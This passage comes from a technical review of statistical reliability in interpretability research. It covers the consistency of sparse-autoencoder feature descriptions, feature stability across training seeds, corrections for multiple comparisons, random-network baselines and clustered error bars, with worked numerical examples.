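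Attention heads can still show the paradox. Suppose a group of heads each lowers the logit difference by about 0.5, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 across heads, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. Every effect is about 12 standard errors from zero, so the finding that these heads matter would replicate easily. But the reliability of their ranking is only 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.2. If the researcher added many heads with no effect and a few with very large ones, so that the standard deviation rose to 0.4, the reliability would be 0.99 with the same measurement error. An ICC therefore depends on the set of items as well as the measurement, and including many inactive components can be enough to make it high.

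In ordinary model testing, too, an average can stay stable while individual scores change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 percentage points, corrected for sampling noise. Gains on other questions offset the loss.

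### Scoring feature descriptions again

The largest test of reliability in interpretability concerns automated descriptions of autoencoder features. A language model, the explainer, reads texts on which a feature fires and describes what they have in common. Another model, or the same one, then scores the description. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated this for features of Pythia-160M and of Apertus-8B, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters. They used four scores:

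- **Simulation** is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those the scorer predicts from the description.
- **Detection** measures how well the scorer separates ten texts that activate the feature from ten that don't. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Fuzzing** asks the scorer whether the marked words in a text are the ones that fit the description. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature fires most strongly on texts that fit the description.

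The team changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of ten example texts from each feature's top hundred, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini), and three rewordings of each description. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
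|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Simulation and detection scores stay consistent when only the wording changes, but every score has an ICC below 0.5 when the example texts or the text collection change.

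Drawing new examples also changed which features ranked highest. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from one draw shared about one feature or fewer with the top ten from another, while two random lists would share about half a feature on average. For fuzzing, the overlap was two or three features. Rewording changed the top ten for detection much less, keeping about nine of the ten features.

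For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Checking whether descriptions are similar therefore can't show whether their scores are stable.

### What the low ICCs mean

van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICC for simulation as a ranking less consistent than chance, and write that mean scores stayed stable across most conditions. Their own averages suggest a different account for new draws. The mean simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Each mean covers about 240 features, so independent noise should move it by only about 0.02. On Apertus the five means came in the same order, from 0.46 down to −0.13. Purity also shifted by about 0.3 in both models.

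Something in each draw evidently affected all the features at once. One possibility is that the random seed picked the same positions in every feature's list of a hundred texts, so that all the features got an easy selection or all got a hard one. The one-way ICC used for draws counts such shifts as noise, which can make it negative. Removing the shifts, using the published means and standard deviations, gives a rough consistency for simulation of 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and for purity of 0.12 and 0.01. The rankings are still very unreliable, but nothing suggests that they are worse than chance.

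Detection is a clearer case of the reliability paradox. Across the five draws, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and between 0.60 and 0.61 on Apertus, yet the ICCs were 0.18 and 0.07, respectively. Scores hardly differed between features, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With ten texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the score moves in steps of 0.05, which means that many features must have had the same score.

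The same paradox explains most of the gap in ICCs between new draws and new wordings. The published ICCs and standard deviations imply a measurement error for detection of about 0.05 in both experiments and both models, so rewording the descriptions produced almost as much noise as drawing new examples. The ICCs were far higher in the rewording experiment because it used a separately sampled set of features, whose scores differed two to three times as much. For simulation, new draws did produce more noise than rewording, with an error of over 0.25 even without the shared shifts, compared with about 0.12.

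By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging detection scores over about 19 draws per feature would raise their reliability on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.8. Apertus would need about 50 draws to reach 0.8. In psychology, redesigning tests has also improved reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable differences between people from fewer than 100 trials per task, after changes that forced participants to process the conflicting information.

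### Procedure against architecture

Researchers often use description scores to argue that one autoencoder design is better than another. van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and found that the choice of design explained far less of the variation in scores than the four procedural choices combined. Design accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, the figure is 15% in their table and 11% in their text. New draws alone accounted for about half the variation in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores. These shares exclude stable differences between features.

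Scores can shift together from one draw of examples to another, which is a good reason not to compare a score in one paper with a score in another. This is weaker evidence against comparisons within a study, because averaging over hundreds of features removes most of the noise in single scores. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.76 for a standard autoencoder and 0.60 for a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of detail. With about 250 features each, that gap is roughly five standard errors. A shared shift could easily exceed the gap if two teams used different examples, but it would largely cancel if one team used the same procedure for both designs.

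Noise also makes the designs look more alike than they are. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor reliability shrinks differences between groups as well as correlations. A standardised difference is the gap between two means divided by the spread of the scores, and noise widens that spread. At a reliability of 0.12, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.17. The differences between designs in this study are mostly small, perhaps partly because the scores are unreliable.

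### When a different score on different text is correct

A feature that fires on assembly language should score differently on Wikipedia and on source code. A low ICC across text collections may therefore reflect specialisation rather than noise. One Pythia feature's description changed from bacteria on general web text to computer viruses on code, and its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another feature's description changed from product descriptions to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.44.

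van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. A more direct test would compare the disagreement between collections with the disagreement within one. Suppose feature scores from the Pile and from code correlate at 0.3. If two draws from the Pile correlate at 0.9, the features really do behave differently on code. If two draws from the Pile also correlate at only 0.3, the collections disagree no more than the Pile disagrees with itself.

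The published results don't allow a direct comparison between changing the text collection and redrawing examples from the same collection, because the experiments also selected examples differently. The explainer received each feature's ten strongest examples when the collection changed, but ten random examples from the top hundred when the draw changed. This difference may explain why detection on Apertus was more reliable across collections (0.41) than across draws from a single collection (0.07), even though changing the collection also changes the examples.

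The study also covers only one layer of each model and one scorer. The team did not test every combination of choices, so the variance shares are approximate. Gemini Flash both reworded the descriptions and scored them, which could make the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o mini did the rewording, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, though the ICC for detection rose from 0.82 to 0.87.

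### Retraining the autoencoder

The tests so far keep the features fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether retraining produces the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

Features have no fixed order, so comparing the two dictionaries requires matching their features first. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the features one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about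 45 degrees.

By this rule, only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, where each dictionary had about 32,000 features, and 30% were shared in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

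Some of the features without a partner had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its nearest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. So a good description score does not guarantee that a feature will reappear when the dictionary is retrained, and a single dictionary probably misses many features that another would contain.

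Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. These figures are higher than the earlier ones but don't contradict them, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors, used a smaller dictionary and studied a different part of the network. The similarity threshold of 0.7 used in both studies is demanding, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given feature.

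The unstable features mattered little individually. They fired less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one, and the reconstruction still worsened much less than when the stable ones were removed. Their descriptions also tended to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, against 11% for stable features.

Unstable features still have some structure that repeats across runs, however. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured most of the space spanned by another's. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well and different runs arrived at different pairs, so a feature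 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For such features, the reproducible unit is the plane. This fits the circuit results described earlier, where resampling the prompts could change the edges but leave much of the behaviour intact.

Stability across seeds also reveals a failure that description scores do not show. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable across seeds, but descriptions of the features could still get high detection scores.

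### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Several changes make features more repeatable, though some have drawbacks. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older design that penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones. But with about 62 active features per token, it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the fixed-number design with 64. More training also reduced the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

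Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as before. In ordinary autoencoders, many features have encoder and decoder vectors that are almost unrelated. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the inner product of each pair at 1 during training, which improved consistency across seeds and nearly eliminated features that never fire.

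*Position* (2025), which calls for researchers to measure feature consistency routinely, reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for autoencoders with a fixed number of active features. This doesn't mean that 80% of the features matched, and it isn't comparable with the 42% or the 75%.

Agreement between dictionaries is also weak evidence if they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, used the same random seed. This may partly explain earlier success in matching features between its layers.

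### Retraining the network under study

What a researcher needs to repeat depends on the claim. The claim "This feature of this released autoencoder fires on diseases" needs only repeated scoring. "GPT-2 has a direction for diseases" should still hold when the researcher retrains the autoencoder. "Networks trained this way develop a direction for diseases" has to hold when the researcher retrains the network, which takes a lot of compute and is rarely done.

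Retraining a network also makes an ICC harder to compute, because head 9.9 in one GPT-2 need not correspond to head 9.9 in another. Researchers must first match the parts by behaviour or align the coordinates, as Li and Ni did with their image classifier. Matching introduces its own bias, because picking the most similar of many candidates produces some agreement even between unrelated networks. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the best match expected by chance.

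In their study of image authenticity, Re Depaolini and Hasson trained a small added network on top of each of several frozen, pretrained image networks to predict human ratings. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with new seeds and new data splits, and mapped which regions of an image drove each prediction. The maps were typically stable within an architecture but generally agreed only weakly between architectures, even when the predictions were about equally accurate. Because the pretrained networks were frozen, agreement within an architecture was probably higher than if they had retrained everything.

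## Testing thousands of components and reporting the best

Choosing the best of many candidates produces false positives even without any retraining. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If none of them matters for a task and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, about 7 will look significant by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). The same test on 16,384 autoencoder features would give about 819 false positives. Correlation between the tests doesn't change these averages, but it makes false positives cluster, so one study may have none and the next 30.

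### Correcting for the number of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 144 independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less however the tests are correlated. Holm's slightly less strict version compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

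For a two-sided test, the Bonferroni correction raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.58 with 144 heads and to 4.67 with 16,384 features. An effect that would just reach 1.96 needs 5.7 times as many prompts to reach 4.67. That is practical if the prompts come from templates, but less so if people have to label them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values, finds the largest rank k at which

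p-value at rank k ≤ (k/m) × target rate

and reports every finding from rank 1 to rank k. Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
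| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, seven of the ten results are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg six. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the fifth result, although its p-value is above its own limit, because the sixth p-value is below its limit. The reasoning is that a cutoff of 0.029 would let through at most 10 × 0.029 = 0.29 false positives on average, which is about 5% of six findings.

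The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. It limits the average share of false findings over repeated studies, so a single study can have a much higher share when tests are strongly correlated.

A permutation test on the maximum score takes correlation into account directly. For a probe trained at every layer, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe at every layer.
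2. Record the highest score at any layer.
3. Repeat, say, 1,000 times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded scores as the threshold.

If neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information, their scores rise and fall together in every shuffle, so the threshold is close to the one for a single layer. A Bonferroni correction would be as strict as if the layers were unrelated. For patching effects, which have no labels to shuffle, a researcher can instead reverse the sign of the effects on randomly chosen prompts. Using the same reversals for every head preserves the correlations between heads. This method assumes that if a head has no average effect, its effects on individual prompts are symmetric around zero.

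In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used the maximum test to check whether the activations of four Polish language models distinguish 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. The threshold for the best layer was an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.74. A fixed score at one layer chosen in advance would need only about 0.60, by the formula given earlier for the AUC's standard deviation. The actual scores were 0.95 to 1.00, well above the threshold. Predicting whether a model would answer correctly about a famous athlete was harder, and one probe scored below its own threshold.

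The maximum test seems the best choice when a claim is about the top few of many correlated heads or layers. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through thousands of features where a few false positives do little harm, and Holm suits a short list of planned claims.

### Corrections in current interpretability research

Several recent studies correct for multiple comparisons. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) has 16 main tests, of which seven are significant before correction and six after Holm's correction. It groups tests that support the same kind of claim and corrects each group together. The grouping matters because splitting a group in two would halve the correction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 combinations of model and intervention, and 14 remain significant.

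*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that all 30 of its headline findings remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction covered only these findings, which were already significant, but it should include every test the researchers ran. The omission probably makes no difference here, because the largest p-value is below 0.001 and all 30 findings would still pass in a list of 1,500 tests.

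Knockoffs are a way to control the false discovery rate when features are correlated. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels. The researcher trains one classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together and calculates

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many features with W above t are false discoveries. The method picks the lowest t that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries within the target.

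*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar first kept the 512 most active features, which doesn't bias the test because this choice ignores the sentiment labels. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected the 129 features with W of at least 0.158. This implies that at most 11 features had W of −0.158 or below.

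The guarantee requires knowing the features' joint distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated as Gaussian. That approximation is doubtful for sparse features, which are often exactly zero. A feature can also fail the test for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information, so the test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations.

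### Why the top score is usually too high

The component with the largest estimate is likely to have been overestimated, so its score is too high on average, even if its effect is real. Correcting the p-value does not remove this bias.

Suppose the true effects of 144 heads follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 logits, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. The largest of 144 normal values is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 0.37. Only half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between heads, so the top head's true effect averages half of 0.37, or 0.19. More prompts reduce the exaggeration:

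| Standard error | Average top estimate | Average true effect of that head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With a standard error of 0.1, the usual 95% confidence interval would contain the top head's true effect only a little over half the time.

The simplest remedy is a held-out estimate, in which the researcher chooses the head using one set of prompts and measures its effect on another. Errors in the second measurement are independent of the choice, so the second estimate is unbiased for the chosen head. Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for each step.

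*ObserverBench* (2026) follows this approach. It ranks 784 heads by their attention, ablates the top 32 on one set of prompts and selects eight of them. On 256 further prompts, ablating these eight has a much larger effect than ablating control heads from the same layers.

Shrinkage uses all the prompts and pulls each estimate towards the average:

shrunken estimate = average + reliability × (estimate − average)

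Here reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences, as in an ICC. It is 0.5 in the first row of the table, so the formula shrinks 0.37 to 0.19. The formula works well for normally distributed effects. In real networks, a few heads often have large effects and most have almost none, so it could shrink a truly large effect too much. I would use held-out prompts wherever they are easy to get.

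### Choosing the best layer

Studies that train a probe at every layer often report only the best score, which is biased in the same way. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels to check that their medical probes detected something real. These shuffled-label probes had an average AUC of 0.488 across all layers, close to chance. But the main results use the layer that scored best on the test questions for each of four models and four writing styles. With layers chosen the same way, the shuffled-label probes had an average AUC of about 0.56 and a maximum of 0.622.

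A baseline of 0.5 is too low for a best-layer score. This hardly matters for the textbook-style questions, because the real probes averaged 0.775 on them. It matters more for clinical notes, where the four real probes scored between 0.607 and 0.681 and the shuffled ones between 0.546 and 0.612. The comparison is rough because the shuffled scores appear to come from an earlier protocol with different test sentences. A fair test would repeat the shuffle many times and compare each real score with the distribution of shuffled scores.

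The method of choosing a layer also changed how well the probes seemed to transfer between writing styles. The average drop from textbook style to the other styles was 0.095 when Mishra and colleagues used the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they chose the layer using textbook questions alone. Some styles may really be easier to decode at other layers, but someone using the probe on new text wouldn't have the answers needed to find the best layer.

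The size of the bias varies between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes networks trained on brain-wave recordings and compares layers chosen on test data with layers chosen on separate validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output only because the researchers chose it on the test data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the same bias was only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

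Nested cross-validation avoids the bias without a separate dataset. Within each training set, an inner round of cross-validation chooses the layer, and the outer test fold is used only for the final score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this with 50 random splits, choosing the layer and the probe's regularisation strength together. The most common combination, which used layer 30, was chosen in only 16 splits, and neighbouring layers scored about the same. The probe's score can therefore be sound even though the data don't identify a single best layer.

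### Comparisons that nobody counts

A researcher who tries three metrics, four prompt templates and five thresholds has 60 possible analyses of one attention head. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, which produce three false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 95%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

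Researchers can easily overlook these comparisons because they may see each change as an improvement to the method and write up only the last version. Adding prompts until a result becomes significant causes a similar problem. Even researchers who never search for significance can differ in their choices. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2020 neuroscience study in which research groups got different results from the same dataset and question.

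The researcher can choose the metric, prompts and threshold in advance, or report all 60 results. The maximum test also works here, as long as the researcher repeats all 60 analyses for each shuffle and records the best result.

Researchers cannot always list their tests in advance, for example when a language model proposes new hypotheses about another model's behaviour. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, under mild conditions, controls the false discovery rate even when the number of hypotheses depends on the data. In the paper's experiments, the method also found more true patterns than comparable methods.

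### The dead salmon and circular analysis

Neuroscientists had similar problems with brain scans, which divide the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis of the time, some voxels appeared to respond. The researchers had left out a correction for the number of voxels to show why one was necessary.

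In the same year, Vul and colleagues criticised studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. Many of these studies had used the same data to pick the voxels that correlated most strongly with a questionnaire score and to report the correlation in those voxels. With 16 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, about two voxels would correlate with the score above 0.8 or below −0.8. Some of the criticised researchers replied that they had corrected for multiple tests. Such a correction supports the claim that a correlation exists, but the reported size is still too large.

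Enkhbayar's study contains a similar circular comparison. It selects features by W, then presents the gap in W between the selected and rejected features, a standardised difference of 1.79, as evidence that the two groups are clearly separate. By the same formula, the top quarter of a set of random normal values would differ from the rest by about 2.7.

### Probes on a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. The random network described earlier, in which a probe predicted sentiment better than chance, was a version of BERT, an older language model. Méloux and colleagues also found that several of its principal components, the directions in which the network's activations vary most, correlated significantly with sentiment.

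They propose comparing the trained network with many random networks of the same architecture, each analysed in exactly the same way. With B random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tested for sentiment in the trained BERT with 1,000 sentences, using 20 random networks for comparison. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When the test was for parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In Pythia-160M, the last layers easily beat the random networks on a test of whether activations encode where places are on a map.

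The sentiment result is weak evidence that training added nothing. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer misses the 0.05 threshold if even one random network scores as well as the trained one. Twenty networks are also too few for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers, which would need at least 239. Comparing the best trained layer with the best layer of each random network would need only 19.

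### Autoencoders and random weights

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can also score well when the network is random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and random networks had similar scores on fuzzing, which tests whether marked words fit a description. The gap was larger in small models. In a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

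A possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. So the trained networks did have more complex features, but the description scores didn't reflect the difference.

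Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder vectors could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

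That version is less random than it sounds, since a similarity of 0.8 leaves only up to 36% of a vector's squared length free to change. Versions with completely frozen parts did worse on some tests. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 for editing facts. In single-feature probing, however, an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the trained one.

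Korznikov and colleagues point out that a large dictionary can raise probing scores by itself, because the test uses whichever of more than 70,000 features best matches each concept. Held-out data wouldn't remove this advantage, because among so many features, some correlate with a concept on new text too, even if training never shaped them to represent it.

### Why correction isn't enough

The dead salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so the active voxels were noise, and correcting for the number of tests could remove them. But the activations of a BERT with random weights still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can use them to predict sentiment slightly better than chance in any sample. With enough sentences, the probe's p-value would be small enough to pass any such correction.

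In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) ablated attention heads in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600, to find those that help the model assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. As a check, he ran the same analysis at positions in ordinary prose, where the model had no code to choose, using a random letter as the target. Even after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate, 309 heads had significantly positive effects and 282 had significantly negative ones.

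Many of those effects may be real, because removing a head can change the score of an unrelated letter. The test was for any effect at all, while the study's aim was to find the heads that matter for choosing a code. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at the prose positions. Testing one half of those positions against the other then showed no significant effect for any head.

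### When a random network is the wrong comparison

An untrained network is the right comparison for a claim that training produced a result. In the brain-wave study, one network's intermediate layer beat its output by 0.202, even when the layer was chosen using validation data. An untrained copy had almost the same pattern across layers, so the advantage came from the architecture.

Other claims need other comparisons:

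| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Training the layers added the information | Random layers with the trained token vectors |
| Training the autoencoder found the features | An autoencoder with random parts, on the same network |
| These heads matter more than similar heads | Matched heads in the same layers |
| This head matters for one kind of decision | The same head's effect where the model makes no such decision |

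The choice of random weights also affects the result. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks whose random weights matched the mean and variance of the trained ones resembled the trained networks more closely than Pythia did before training. For some measurements, a random network is not useful. On the names task, it would score "Mary" and "John" almost equally, so normalised recovery would divide by a number close to zero.

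Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could raise a score. A sentiment probe might do better on a trained network's activations because training made individual words easier to identify, even if the model never uses sentiment. The comparison also can't resolve non-identifiability, because two rival circuits for the same behaviour could both beat every random network.

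## Calculating error bars for interpretability results

A study's error bars depend on what the researcher counts as one observation. Suppose a researcher fills each of ten sentence templates with 100 sets of random names, patches the same attention head in all 1,000 prompts and divides the standard deviation of the effects by √1,000. This formula assumes 1,000 independent draws. But prompts from the same template share their wording and length, so their effects tend to be similar, and the study has only ten draws of wording and length.

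The unit of replication is whatever a repeat of the study would replace with new samples. If a claim is about sentences of this general kind, a repeat would use new templates, so the template is the unit. If the claim is only about these ten templates, a repeat would keep them and change the names, so each prompt can be a unit, and the standard error comes from the variation within templates. The same reasoning applies to several replies to one prompt or many tokens from one document. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every data row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

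### The design effect

When each template supplies m prompts, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the fraction of the variance that lies between templates. The formula adds ρ for each of the m − 1 other prompts that share a prompt's template.

With 100 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. If single-prompt effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.087, compared with 0.019 if all the prompts were independent. Adding more names hardly helps, because the effective number of prompts can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, or 10 / 0.2 = 50.

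*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

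In that test, ρ was 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Interpretability researchers can estimate ρ from the effects they measure on individual prompts.

A source of variation adds to sampling error only if it would change when the study is repeated. Qiu grouped another maths test into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample included problems from just 12 combinations, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix. Similarly, name order adds no sampling error to a patching study that always uses equal numbers of both orders.

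### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error from the social sciences that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. For each cluster, such as a template, the researcher adds up the deviations from the overall average and squares the sum:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(total of the squared cluster sums)

Deviations in the same direction accumulate before squaring, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. Here are invented effects for four templates with two prompts each and an overall average of 1.2:

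| Template | Effects | Deviations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9, 1.1 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.4 |
| C | 1.1, 1.3 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.8, 1.0 | −0.4, −0.2 | −0.6 |

The squared sums total 1.52, so the clustered standard error is √1.52/8 = 0.154, compared with 0.122 from the ordinary formula. On real results for Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on one reading test and 1.10 times on another.

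The clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. If each template has the same number of prompts, it is safer to average the results within each template and analyse the four averages. The standard error of their mean is 0.178, and with only four values, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is therefore 0.63 to 1.77, compared with 0.96 to 1.44 from the ordinary formula.

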